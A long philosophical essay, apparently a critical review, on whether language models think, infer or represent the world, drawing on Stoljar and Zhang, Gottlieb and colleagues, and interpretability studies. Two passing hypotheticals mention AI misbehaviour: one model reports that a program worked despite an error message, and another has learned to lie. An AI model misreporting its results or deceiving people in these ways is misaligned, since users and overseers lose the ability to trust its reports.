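Stoljar and Zhang accept I1 and I3, so Gottlieb and colleagues focus on I2. I2 needs defending, even if it may look obvious, because some adjectives cancel the noun that follows them. A toy passport, for example, isn't a passport. "Incorrect" seems to work more like "expired", since an expired passport is still a passport. A teacher who finds a bad inference in a pupil's mathematics homework still thinks the pupil made an inference.

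Philosophers disagree about what an inference is, and Gottlieb and colleagues check I2 against three accounts. According to Paul Boghossian, people infer a conclusion when they take their premises to support it. A gambler who expects black after a run of reds takes the run to support his expectation, even though it doesn't. Gottlieb and colleagues compare this to a person who sees a straight stick as bent but still sees the stick.

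Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require less of the reasoner. On their account, a bare inferential transition is a step between sentence-like mental states that follows a rule built into the mind, and it needn't be slow, conscious or reflective. The rule applies because of the form of those states, whatever they are about, and it can be a bad rule. Gottlieb and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known fallacy called affirming the consequent:

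If it rained, the street is wet.

The street is wet.

Therefore, it rained.

This is a poor choice for their purpose. The premises don't entail the conclusion, but they generally confirm it, since a wet street is more likely if it rained. The inference is therefore correct by the definition that Gottlieb and colleagues take from Stoljar and Zhang. To infer incorrectly in this sense, a mind would need a stranger rule, such as one that leads from the same premises to the conclusion that it did *not* rain. Nothing in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account seems to rule out a mind with such a rule, so I2 is safe.

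Their account also allows for slips, in which something interferes and a mind fails to follow its own rules of inference. A slip isn't strictly an inference, but only a mind that has such rules can fail to follow them, so a slip still shows that the subject can infer, and therefore think.

Cameron Buckner's account of inference is meant to cover animals and infants as well. He treats the simplest inferences as judgements that a new situation resembles familiar ones. Lions rarely hunt giraffes, which can kick hard, but in his example a group of lions in the Selous Game Reserve had learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed was safe to attack. Gottlieb and colleagues extend the example by imagining that a storm has left the sand slightly too shallow to trap a giraffe's legs. A lioness can't see the difference, so she attacks and gets kicked in the head. They say she still made an inference,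 though a bad one.

The lioness seems to have been unlucky rather than irrational. Giraffes in that riverbed had usually got stuck, so what she saw was evidence that this one would too. A better example of irrationality would be a lioness who charged giraffes on hard ground because the light was the same as on the day of a successful hunt. She too would be judging that two situations were alike, so Buckner could count her judgement as an inference, and I2 holds on his account as well.

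### Whether R1 survives the argument

Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that R1 is false and should be replaced by Irrational-Think, but the two claims are compatible. The fact that every sunken ship was once afloat doesn't show that any ship has ever sunk. Likewise, even if anything irrational must be thinking, there may be nothing that is irrational overall. The table compares Irrational-Think with the general principle behind R1, that all thinkers are mostly rational.

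| Possible subject | Compatible with the principle behind R1? | Compatible with Irrational-Think? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks and mostly infers well | Yes | Yes |
| Thinks and mostly infers badly | No | Yes |
| Mostly infers badly without thinking | Yes | No |
| Neither infers nor thinks | Yes | Yes |

If every actual subject belongs in the top row or the bottom one, both claims are true. Stoljar and Zhang can therefore accept the whole argument from irrationality. They can add that a language model, which would be irrational if it thought, belongs in the bottom row. (A subject that thought by association, without inferring anything, would be a different sort of exception to R1.)

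To refute the principle, Gottlieb and colleagues need an example of someone who thinks but mostly infers badly. A person who reasons badly for ten minutes while playing roulette is not a counterexample, because R1 allows for lapses.

A mostly irrational human would not strictly refute R1 either, because R1 is only about language models. Such a person would instead undermine the general principle that supports R1, though one exception would barely weaken that principle if it says only that thinkers are by and large rational. The exception would matter most to the thought experiment about the subject who never responds correctly to evidence, because we could no longer assume that such a subject is better described as not thinking.

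### Looking for an irrational thinker

People with severe delusions are the obvious candidates for thinkers who are not mostly rational. Daniel Paul Schreber, a senior judge in Dresden, spent years in an asylum believing that God was using rays to turn him into a woman. He wrote his own legal appeals against the court order that had taken away control of his affairs, and in 1902 he won. The director of the asylum, who had testified against him, reported that he talked well at dinner about politics, law and art. Schreber's delusion affected nearly everything in his life, but he drew sensible conclusions from it, and he reasoned well enough about other things to persuade a court.

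Experiments also suggest that people with delusions respond to evidence, though often hastily. In a common experiment, the participant knows that one jar contains 85 red beads and 15 blue, and that another contains the reverse. The experimenter secretly chooses a jar and draws beads from it until the participant is sure which jar it is. Many people with delusions decide after one or two beads, while most other people ask for more. But each red bead multiplies the odds of the mostly red jar by 85/15, so after two red beads its probability is already about 0.97.

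Stich described a more extreme case in 1983. Mrs T had followed politics as a young woman and lost her memory in old age. When asked what had happened to President McKinley, she replied that he had been assassinated, but she couldn't say whether he was dead or what an assassination was. Most people who hear about Mrs T doubt that she still believed McKinley was assassinated, although she produced the right sentence. This favours Stoljar and Zhang, because it suggests that a belief disappears when a person can no longer draw any sensible conclusions from it. But Mrs T drew hardly any conclusions at all, which makes her case different from that of someone who draws many bad ones.

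Suppose a man takes a drug that reverses how he learns from experience. He expects the next loaf of bread to poison him because every loaf he has eaten was nourishing, and he expects the stairs to collapse because they have always held. When asked why he trusts a method that never works, he replies that its past failures are the best reason to expect it to succeed. He is evidently thinking, even though nearly everything he infers is wrong.

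A follower of Davidson would say that we understand this man only because of his past. His words got their meanings when he used them sensibly, and they keep those meanings for a while after he stops. If so, his case shows that a thinker can become mostly irrational, but not that something could think if it had been irrational from the start, as Stoljar and Zhang's language model would have been.

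David Hume's argument about induction could make all humans counterexamples to the claim that a thinker must be mostly rational. Hume argued that people expect bread to nourish them because it has done so before, and that this reasoning assumes the future will resemble the past. People can't prove that assumption by logic, since bread could become poisonous tomorrow without contradiction, or from experience, since any argument from experience already relies on it. Hume concluded that people reason this way out of habit.

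A small calculation shows what is at stake. A woman and her brother have each seen nine loaves, all of them nourishing, and are wondering about a tenth. She began by treating every possible sequence of ten good and bad loaves as equally likely. Half of the sequences that begin with nine good loaves end with another good one, so for her the chance that the tenth will nourish is 1/2, as it was before she had seen any bread. Her brother began by treating every possible proportion of good loaves as equally likely. By a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, the chance for him is now

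(9 + 1) / (9 + 2) = 10/11 ≈ 0.91

The nine loaves have confirmed the brother's expectation but not his sister's. The two differ because they started with different assumptions, and neither can defend theirs by pointing to more loaves.

If correct inferences require a justified starting assumption, and Hume is right that people have none, then most human inferences about the future are incorrect. People would then be irrational by Stoljar and Zhang's definition, and since people do think, the principle behind R1 would be false. Stoljar and Zhang would do better to say that people are allowed to start, like the brother, from an assumption they haven't argued for. But then they have to explain why a language model isn't allowed to start from the assumption that writers usually report facts. They could reply that no current model does this. That may be true, but it is a claim about how models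 work, and the principle that thinkers are mostly rational can't establish it.

### An interpreter meets a chatbot

Davidson and Dennett are usually classed as interpretationists, who hold that something has beliefs if an interpreter who assumes it is largely rational can make good sense of what it says and does. If interpretationism is true, thinkers must be mostly rational, because anything that fails to look rational under interpretation doesn't have beliefs.

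But an interpretationist can't then use R2 as Stoljar and Zhang do. Suppose a chatbot says that the French embassy in Rwanda is probably in Kigali. An interpreter could attribute to it a belief about which words follow which, and an unsupported inference from that belief to a fact about Rwanda. Or she could attribute to it the beliefs that Kigali is the capital and that embassies are usually in capitals. By the principle of charity, she should choose the second interpretation, just as the friend by the water should conclude that "yawl" probably meant a ketch. If no charitable interpretation works, she should conclude that the chatbot has no beliefs. She never has grounds for saying that it thinks and is mostly irrational. So for an interpretationist, R2 is true only if language models don't think, and she would have to establish that before relying on R2, which would make the argument from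 rationality circular.

Davidson didn't believe that conversation alone could settle whether a computer thinks. In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine. Davidson objected in a 1990 essay that the judge can't see how the machine's words are connected to the world. This objection is closer to Bender and Koller's than to R2. Someone who accepts all of Davidson's views may well conclude that ChatGPT doesn't think, but not because it reasons badly.

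Cappelen and Dever also start from behaviour, but they do not claim that having beliefs consists in behaving rationally. They observe that ChatGPT answers questions. They argue that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, that anything that knows things believes them, and that anything that can choose answers and actions to suit its goals can reason. They treat these links as good evidence rather than definitions. A detective can reasonably suspect a person found with a knife beside a corpse, even though that person might be innocent. Similarly, ChatGPT's behaviour is evidence that it thinks, even if a machine could behave like a thinker without thinking.

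Cappelen and Dever are confident in their starting point because people are so good at recognising minds. They would put the success rate well above 99 per cent, since almost nobody mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine. People also soon saw through early chatbots such as ELIZA, which relied on simple rules. But people built up this record in a world where almost everything that talked was human. A birdwatcher may identify ducks correctly all his life and still be bad at spotting decoys. A language model learns from human writing, so it would sound like someone with beliefs whether or not it had any. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge in a footnote that people might be detecting a feature that usually accompanies minds, which would make their judgements about language models less reliable. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is more cautious. It treats people's habit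 of attributing beliefs, desires and knowledge to chatbots as a reason to attribute them, though one that other findings could defeat, and it asks for greater care over consciousness.

Critics often reply that language models make mistakes no thinker would make. Cappelen and Dever describe an old puzzle about a farmer who must ferry a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river one at a time. When they changed the puzzle so that everything fitted in the boat at once, ChatGPT still gave the traditional series of crossings. It gave the simple answer after they told it to read the question carefully. They also cite tests in which GPT-4 named a celebrity's mother 79 per cent of the time, but identified the celebrity from the mother's name only 33 per cent of the time. They reply that people also have trouble recalling facts in reverse, and that nobody doubts that an eight-year-old has beliefs,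 even though children that age contradict themselves and make things up.

This is a fair answer to critics who argue from mistakes, but Stoljar and Zhang argue from where a model gets its premises. A better test of R2 is whether a model changes its conclusions when its evidence changes. In one of Cappelen and Dever's examples, ChatGPT attributes *The Varieties of Reference* to John McDowell, then revises its answer when a user says that Gareth Evans wrote it. A thinker who responded correctly to that evidence would do the same, but so would a system that had merely learned that people usually apologise after a correction. Such a system would presumably accept wrong corrections too, so a model that accepted good corrections and resisted bad ones would be harder to explain in this way.

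### Coherence and evidence

Much of the behaviour that makes a chatbot look rational is coherence. For example, the chatbot doesn't say that Kigali is Rwanda's capital in one sentence and deny it in the next. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish coherence norms from norms about responding to evidence, and norms for beliefs held at one time from norms for changing beliefs over time. A model could satisfy every coherence norm and still respond badly to its evidence, so R2 could still be true.

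Conversely, someone can respond sensibly to her evidence and still hold beliefs that can't all be true. Suppose a historian has good evidence for each of the 300 claims in her book, so that each is 99 per cent likely to be true. She also knows that if the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. She therefore believes each claim and also believes that at least one of them is false.

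Coherence also applies to how strongly someone believes things. A person who is 70 per cent confident that it will rain should be 30 per cent confident that it won't. To ask whether a language model meets this standard, one needs a measure of its confidence, and its probabilities for tokens don't directly provide one. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and adding up the probabilities of all the ways it might say yes and all the ways it might say no:

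confidence in p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If a model gives a probability of 0.54 to replies that amount to yes, 0.06 to replies that amount to no, and the rest to replies that change the subject, its confidence in yes is 0.54 / 0.60, or 90 per cent. The measure assumes the model answers sincerely, so it wouldn't work on a model that had learned to lie.

Nothing guarantees that the results will be coherent. A model might turn out to be 70 per cent confident that p and 60 per cent confident that not-p. Hofweber and colleagues use an argument by James Joyce to explain why this would be a fault in anything that aims at truth. They measure inaccuracy by taking the distance of each confidence from the truth (1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one), squaring it and adding up the results:

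| Confidence in p and in not-p | Inaccuracy if p is true | Inaccuracy if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The confidences that add up to 1 are more accurate whether p is true or false, so a model that aimed at the truth would have no reason to keep the others. Joyce proved in 1998 that every incoherent set of confidences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be.

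The argument applies only to something that aims at truth, and Hofweber and colleagues deny that a purely pretrained model does. The web is full of contradictions, and if a claim appears on half the pages and its opposite on the other half, a model that reflects both is doing what it was trained to do. People have a reason to avoid contradictions because the world they learn from contains none. A model acquires a similar reason if its developers also train it to be truthful, or pretrain it on text selected for being true.

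Most chatbots have been through both kinds of training, so when one contradicts itself, it is hard to tell whether it is failing to be coherent or succeeding at reproducing incoherent text. To separate the two, some of the same researchers trained a new model from scratch on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could control. Hofweber and colleagues report that the model's internal probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was, which they take as a sign that coherence norms have some effect. But when the researchers tried to change what the model believed, its updates fell far short of an ideal reasoner's.

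Hofweber and colleagues doubt that the norms for responding to evidence apply to current language models, because it isn't clear what a model's evidence would be. People get evidence by perceiving things and talking to each other. A developer who retrains or edits a model changes its beliefs from outside, much as a blow to the head might change a person's. In this respect the model would be arational rather than irrational, like a toaster, even if its beliefs should still be consistent with each other.

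Such a model would be a better counterexample to R1 than a deluded person. It would have beliefs, which Gottlieb and colleagues count as thoughts, but it would not be rational in Stoljar and Zhang's sense, because it would never draw conclusions from evidence, well or badly. Stoljar and Zhang could answer that having beliefs without ever reasoning from them isn't yet thinking. The example also depends on models having no evidence. That was easier to maintain about the chatbots of 2024 than about a model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message. If that model then reported that the program worked, it would look very much like someone ignoring the evidence.

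## Could a model think by association, without inferring?

Stoljar and Zhang could say that a model that has beliefs but never reasons from them isn't thinking. But one thought can lead to another without reasoning, as when the smell of bread reminds someone of their grandmother. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only in this way. Such a model would have thoughts even though, like a toaster, it would be arational.

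### A mind that makes no inferences

When someone hears "Paris" and thinks of France, a stored link takes her from one thought to the other, with no rule or reasoning in between. Such links are often stronger in one direction. Mangoes make people think of fruit more often than fruit makes them think of mangoes. A link also isn't a judgment that something is true. The word "unscrupulous" can make someone think of lawyers without her judging that lawyers are unscrupulous.

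Inference, unlike association, does not depend on a stored link between two ideas. Someone who learns that every shop in a street closes at six, and that the bakery is in that street, can work out when the bakery closes, even if she has never connected bakeries with six o'clock. She could do the same for a shop she had never heard of.

A model that thought only by association would be a counterexample to R1. It would think, but it would make no inferences, so it could not be rational in Stoljar and Zhang's sense. R2 would therefore be true, but not for the reason Stoljar and Zhang give, because the model would not be drawing conclusions from premises that failed to support them.

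Gottlieb and colleagues' thesis is about the steps between a model's thoughts, whatever machinery carries them out. They reject the argument that a neural network can only associate because it consists of weighted connections. A brain also consists of connected cells, and people make inferences.

Stoljar and Zhang might reply that association isn't thinking. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that people ordinarily call it thinking, as in "That made me think of lawyers!" But a person who says this can also reason about lawyers. Mrs T said that McKinley had been assassinated but couldn't say whether he was dead. She seems to have kept only an association between McKinley and assassination, and most people doubt that she still believed he had been assassinated. A purely associative model would be in her position on every subject. Gottlieb and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a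 model's states represent the world, which they admit is controversial. Without that assumption, they have no counterexample to R1.

### Lutefisk and the bell

Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of step by what it takes to change them. They borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in which someone eats lutefisk, a Nordic dish of dried fish soaked in lye, and vomits. Afterwards the smell of it makes her feel sick, and it still does after she learns that there was poison on the fish and that the lutefisk itself was harmless. By contrast, the man who concludes from a wet street that it rained can drop that conclusion at once if a neighbour tells him that a cleaning lorry wet the street.

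According to Mandelbaum, only extinction and counterconditioning change an association. A dog that always hears a bell before it gets food will come to salivate at the sound. In extinction, the bell then rings many times without food, so the link weakens and the dog stops salivating. Counterconditioning gives something a new, opposite value. For example, a dog that likes to leave the yard will stop trying if its collar shocks it every time.

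The change also has to act directly on the step in question. Brain surgery could stop someone from associating Paris with France or from doing long division, so its effects don't show which kind of step it destroyed. With that restriction, the argument runs:

A1. If extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a step between two mental states, but rational intervention cannot, the step is probably associative.

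A2. Extinction and counterconditioning can directly change a language model's mental steps, but rational intervention cannot.

Therefore, a language model's mental steps are probably associative.

Like R1 and R2, A2 doesn't assert that models have minds. It concerns the steps they would take if they had them.

### Training and temperature

Gottlieb and colleagues defend A2 by considering four ways of changing what a trained model does. The first is to continue its pretraining. They imagine a model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical but meaningless sentence. Given "sleep", the model produces "furiously". Its developers then train it on all of Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", and eventually it produces "peacefully" instead. Gottlieb and colleagues call this extinction, because "sleep" appears repeatedly in the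 new training text without "furiously".

The comparison is loose, because in extinction the bell rings and nothing follows, whereas in a text some token nearly always comes next. Each update lowers the score for "furiously" by raising the scores of other words, so the model learns new pairings as well as losing an old one. This still looks like conditioning, though, and nobody has given the model a reason to prefer "peacefully".

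Fine-tuning is the second way, and Gottlieb and colleagues concentrate on reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model that has learned from internet forums might tell users "that's a stupid question". Human raters give such replies low scores, and further training stops the insults. Gottlieb and colleagues classify this as counterconditioning because the low scores attach a negative value to the reply. They use "negative value" to mean whatever discourages a behaviour, and don't claim that the model feels anything.

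A developer can also change the settings that control how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. One of these is the temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model has to complete "Paris is in" and considers only three tokens:

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.992 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
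| the | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Europe | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

A high temperature makes the output more varied, and at zero the program always picks the most likely token. Gottlieb and colleagues deny that changing the temperature directly changes any mental step. They compare it to wiring electrodes into someone's brain so that she thinks of food whenever she tries to solve an equation, which would reveal nothing about how she used to solve equations. The table supports their view more simply, because the program applies the temperature after the network has calculated its scores, does so in the same way for every prompt, and never changes how the tokens rank.

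### Giving a model reasons

The fourth way is to talk to the model, and here A2 is at its weakest. Gottlieb and colleagues consider a prompt that gives three pairs of numbers and asks for the missing one:

x = 1, y = 3

x = 2, y = 5

x = 3, y = 7

x = 4, y = ?

For x = 4, models answer 9, as they would if they had found the rule y = 2x + 1. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the pattern from the prompt without further training. A stored link between 4 and 9 wouldn't help, since another prompt might pair 4 with 23. The model could also get 9 by adding 2 to the last answer. Asking about x = 50 instead would distinguish the two methods, because the rule gives 101 and adding 2 gives 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that in-context learning doesn't look much like associative learning, especially if it uses rules.

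Gottlieb and colleagues nevertheless deny that a user who talks to a model is persuading it rationally. Suppose a model believes that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, and a user tells it that Baltimore isn't in Texas. This is a good reason to drop the belief, but they argue that it can be the model's own reason only if the model believes what the user said. Philosophers disagree about whether someone's reason is a belief, a proposition or a fact, but on each view the person must have the relevant belief. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are presumably stored in its weights, which stay frozen during a conversation. So the model cannot form the belief that Baltimore isn't in Texas, and cannot change its mind for that reason.

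This argument would also rule out some human reasoning. Henry Molaison had brain surgery in 1953 and afterwards could form almost no lasting memories of facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner once asked him to remember the number 584, and he still knew it 15 minutes later. He explained that he had remembered the 8, subtracted it from the digits' total of 17 to get 9, and split the 9 into 5 and 4. Molaison plainly reasoned from what Milner had told him, although he soon forgot both the number and the method. If a neighbour had told him about the cleaning lorry, he could have stopped believing that it had rained, and then made the same mistake the next morning.

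Weights resemble lasting memory in this respect, but a network also carries information in its activations, the numbers that each layer computes afresh from the prompt. A model's occurrent judgements, if it has any, would presumably be found there. Gottlieb and colleagues count occurrent judgements as thoughts, so it is hard to see why a model could not reason from one while the conversation lasted. They could insist that only a standing belief can be someone's reason, but that would imply that Molaison had no reason for subtracting 8 from 17.

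Gottlieb and colleagues also consider a less demanding idea, that a prompt might persuade a model rationally by shifting its attention. A language model's attention mechanism determines how much each token affects the processing of the others. The philosopher Susanna Siegel holds that a person's attention can be rational or irrational when something the person has inferred controls it. For instance, an employer who has drawn conclusions from a prejudice may look for the wrong things in a CV, whereas turning towards a gunshot is a reflex. We would have to know whether a model makes inferences before we could apply Siegel's account to it, and that is the question at issue.

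Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that chatting with a model gives us, at best, no better evidence about what kind of mind it has. That conclusion is too weak to support A2, the claim that rational intervention cannot change a model's mental steps. Without evidence that it cannot, A2 remains unproved.

Association is a reasonable alternative to inference as an explanation of what happens in a chat. When a user mentions a cleaning lorry, the word "lorry" may activate thoughts of hoses and water, so that the model associates the wet street less strongly with rain. The model might give the same reply whether it associated or inferred, so researchers would have to look inside the network to find out which it did.

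### A rule learned by training

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and looked inside it to study variable binding. Variable binding is the ability to keep track of which value currently belongs to which variable. Gottlieb and colleagues had cited work by Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan as evidence that transformers don't use variable binding, although they did not base their argument on it.

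Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 short programs. Each had sixteen lines that gave a letter a value, either a digit or another letter, and a last line that asked for the value of one letter. Here is a shortened program of the same kind:

```
c = 7
d = c
k = 2
j = k
b = j
w = j
#w:
```

To find w, one has to go from w to j, j to k, and k to 2. The lines for b, c and d are distractions. The chains in the experiment had one to four steps. Nobody gave the network a rule for following them. It started with random weights and learned by predicting the answers to 450,000 of the programs, and the researchers tested it on 49,000 others.

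Its accuracy rose in stages. For the first 800 training steps it was right about 12 per cent of the time, barely better than picking a digit at random, because it had learned only that the answer should be a digit. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent when it began giving the number on the first line, or sometimes the one on the second. This shortcut often worked because the programs tended to put the ends of long chains near the top. In the program above, the shortcut would give 7. Much later in training, accuracy rose again and eventually passed 99.9 per cent.

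To find out how the trained network did this, the researchers ran it on pairs of programs that differed only in the digit at the end of the chain. They copied the activations at one point in the network from one run into the other and checked whether the answer changed to match. This let them trace the digit through the layers, from the line where it first appeared to the next line in the chain, and so on to the final question. One component took part in both the second and third steps, so the network had not learned a separate method for each. The researchers also found two groups of activation patterns, one for digits and one for letters. Swapping only the digit patterns changed the answer as predicted 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the letter patterns did so 87 per cent of the time.

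The network kept the shortcut and still used it for programs with the answer on the first line. In the four-step programs, the researchers lost track of the digit partway along the chain. They did not test longer chains, and a network with twelve layers could not follow arbitrarily long chains this way, because more steps require more layers. But the method doesn't depend on which letters and digits a program contains. A stored link between w and 2 could not produce the right answer, because w has a different value in the next program. Millière and Buckner call the method a clear case of a content-independent process, one that works the same way whatever its inputs are about. They leave open whether it meets the stricter conditions for inference that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum set.

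This is a problem for A1. Wu's network only reads programs, so nobody can change its rule by arguing with it. More training could weaken the rule, for example training on programs where the answer is always the digit on the last line that has one. By Gottlieb and colleagues' standards, that would be extinction or counterconditioning. A1 would then imply that the network's steps were probably associative, although looking inside shows that it follows a rule.

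Gottlieb and colleagues could answer that A1 is about mental steps and that such a small network has no mind. That is probably true, but developers also train large language models by adjusting weights to reduce errors, and this method can strengthen or weaken a rule as easily as an associative link. If prompts don't count as rational intervention because they don't change the weights, and every change to the weights counts as conditioning, then a model that inferred would get the same result on the test as one that associated. We couldn't use the test to tell them apart.

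The test works better on people because a method that changes one of their responses may not change another. An argument can change what a person infers but not what makes her feel sick, so which methods work on her tells us something about how she got from one thought to the next.

### Syllogisms in a language model

Wu's network learned nothing except how to solve one kind of puzzle. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for something similar in GPT-2 Medium, a model that OpenAI had trained on ordinary web pages. They gave it the start of an argument and compared the probabilities of two endings:

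All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are ...

The right ending is C, but a model could wrongly answer B by repeating the first premise, "All A are B". The researchers found that the network's early layers do lean towards this repetition. Other components then detect that B has occurred twice and suppress it, so the network answers C.

The researchers disabled this group of components, or circuit, to see whether the model got worse. Separately, they disabled all the comparable components outside the circuit to see whether it could do the task alone.

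| Type of argument | Example of the premises | Does the model need the circuit? | Is the circuit enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | All A are B. All B are C. | Yes | Yes |
| True premises | All men are humans. All humans are mortal. | Yes | Yes |
| False premises | All pilots are people. All people are blond. | Yes | No |

Something outside the circuit therefore affects how the model handles false premises. Kim and colleagues suspected that the model's knowledge of the world was interfering, so they changed the subject of the argument, such as "pilots," to another word. This should make no difference, because the argument is valid whoever it is about. The change had almost no effect on average when the arguments used letters, but it noticeably weakened the model's preference for the right ending when they used words. That weakening varied a great deal between arguments.

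Gottlieb and colleagues might see this interference as a sign that the model was associating rather than inferring. But Millière and Buckner cite research showing that people, too, are more likely to accept an invalid syllogism when its conclusion is believable, and nobody concludes from this that people never reason. The interference shows that the model had associations that could get in the way, but it may also have been inferring.

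A more serious doubt is whether the circuit amounts to logic. A network that relied on suppressing a repeated word might also answer C after "All A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, all A are", where C doesn't follow. The researchers scored fifteen forms of syllogism, all of them valid, so their results don't rule this out. Kim and colleagues remark that an expert would instead apply abstract rules. GPT-2 Medium also performed poorly, getting 67 per cent of these arguments right and only 4 per cent of those in one of the other forms.

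These results are weaker evidence of inference than those of Wu and colleagues, but they come from an actual language model. The circuit looked nearly the same in a version of the model that had received extra training on arguments, so it apparently came from learning to predict web text. Training a model to predict text can evidently produce a process, though a fragile one, that works on letters the model has no particular associations with.

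### Proofs and the reasoning behind them

Current models can do more than complete syllogisms. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the manuscripts covered 372 families of related results. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. After these changes, about 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

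Mathematicians have not yet independently verified many of the results, but those that hold up are hard to explain as recitation, since the training data presumably contained no solutions to problems nobody had solved. They are also hard to explain by association alone. Suppose a model writes a 200-step proof, picking each step because it usually follows steps like the last. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of being valid, the whole proof has a 0.95²⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 28,000. A model that regularly produced valid proofs of this length would have to be far more reliable at each step, or notice and correct its mistakes.

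But a valid proof doesn't show how its author found it. In principle, a program could generate random strings and keep any that Lean accepted. Its proofs would be valid even though it had inferred nothing, but it would take far too long to find anything interesting. No real model works like this, but one might combine good hunches with a lot of trial and error. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of each was involved in OpenAI's case. The company didn't publish its prompts or name the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

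Gottlieb and colleagues would add that a task can require inference without the model itself inferring, just as a person's early visual system, rather than the person, makes the inferences involved in seeing. The comparison is less persuasive for proofs than for simpler tasks, because a model that writes a proof sets out each step and can use on page nine a result it established on page two. This seems to be something the model itself does, if anything is, provided that the written steps actually help it reach the conclusion.

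Developers now train many models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but a model may write a line and then not use it. A person who does a long calculation on paper, by contrast, uses the result of one line to work out the next. Millière and Buckner report evidence that the quality of a model's written reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answer is right. Some models performed better after training on invalid or nonsensical reasoning.

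Writing does, however, help models with problems that need many steps in a row. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it produces a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue from there. This would let a network like Wu's follow a longer chain of letters, a few steps at a time. Researchers can test whether a model relies on a particular written line by changing the line and seeing whether the answer changes, much as Wu and colleagues did with activations.

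In a proof, the steps are part of the answer. A model can write nonsense and still give the correct sum, but Lean will reject a proof that contains a nonsensical step. Evidence that a model's answer may not depend on its written reasoning therefore counts less against proofs than against other tasks. That evidence still applies to whatever the model wrote before the proof. OpenAI has released only abridged summaries of that reasoning, for ten of the 372 families.

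If models do infer when they prove theorems, Gottlieb and colleagues are wrong to think that models only associate, and such models are not a counterexample to R1. But this would not help Stoljar and Zhang, because the steps of a valid proof are correct inferences by their definition. They could still rely on their claim that a model reasons correctly only about tokens. Lean checks a proof by applying formal rules to strings of symbols, which doesn't require knowing what a prime number is, and a sceptic could say that the model does the same.

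## How a state formed by text could represent things outside language

A sceptic can grant that a language model reasons but argue that it reasons only about strings of text. The usual reply is that training on text can give a model extra-linguistic representations, which are internal states about things other than words, such as a city or a prime number. Whether a model has any depends on what it takes for one thing to represent another, a question philosophers debated long before language models existed, often using frogs as an example.

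### Information and use

According to Millière and Buckner, theories that explain representation in scientific terms have largely converged on two conditions. The information condition requires a state to carry reliable information about the thing it represents. The use condition requires that information to guide what the system does next.

Tree rings carry information about rainfall because many trees grow wide rings in wet years and narrow ones in dry years. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe two ways of making this idea precise. Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is true only if the probability that it is true, given the state and suitable background conditions, is 1. Other philosophers require only that the state make it more probable.

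Tree rings record past droughts, but they fail the use condition because the tree doesn't use that record. The metal strip in Dretske's thermostat meets the condition because its bending switches on the boiler.

In a language model, the candidates for representations are patterns of activation. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", the next verb should be "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Suppose a certain pattern occurs whenever the subject is plural, and the model writes "is" if researchers alter that pattern. The pattern then meets both conditions, but it carries information about grammar, which is still a fact about words.

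### The frog, the fly and the bee

Meeting both conditions isn't enough, because a representation must also be capable of being wrong. Frogs snap at flies and occasionally at bees. Suppose that at any moment a frog has a fly in front of it with probability 0.019 and a bee with probability 0.001, and never both. A certain state of the frog's brain occurs exactly when one of them is there.

| What is in front of the frog | Probability beforehand | Probability given the state |
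|---|---|---|
| A fly | 0.019 | 0.95 |
| A bee | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The state makes each insect 50 times more probable, so on the weaker definition it carries information about both. On Dretske's definition, it carries only the information that a fly or a bee is there. If the state represents whatever it carries information about, a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake, because a fly or a bee was there. Adding the use condition doesn't make it a mistake, since the frog snaps at both insects.

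Most theories solve this problem by appealing to the state's function. A heart pumps blood and makes noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is its function. Frogs with the state survived because it led them to flies they could eat. Its function is therefore to occur when a fly is present, so when a bee triggers it, the frog misrepresents the bee as a fly.

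A state's function isn't always so clear. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the philosopher Karen Neander's view that the corresponding state in a toad represents small, dark, moving objects. On this view, a toad that snaps at a bee has represented it correctly but is unlucky. Both descriptions fit the same evolutionary history, so even someone who knows exactly how a state evolved may not know what it represents.

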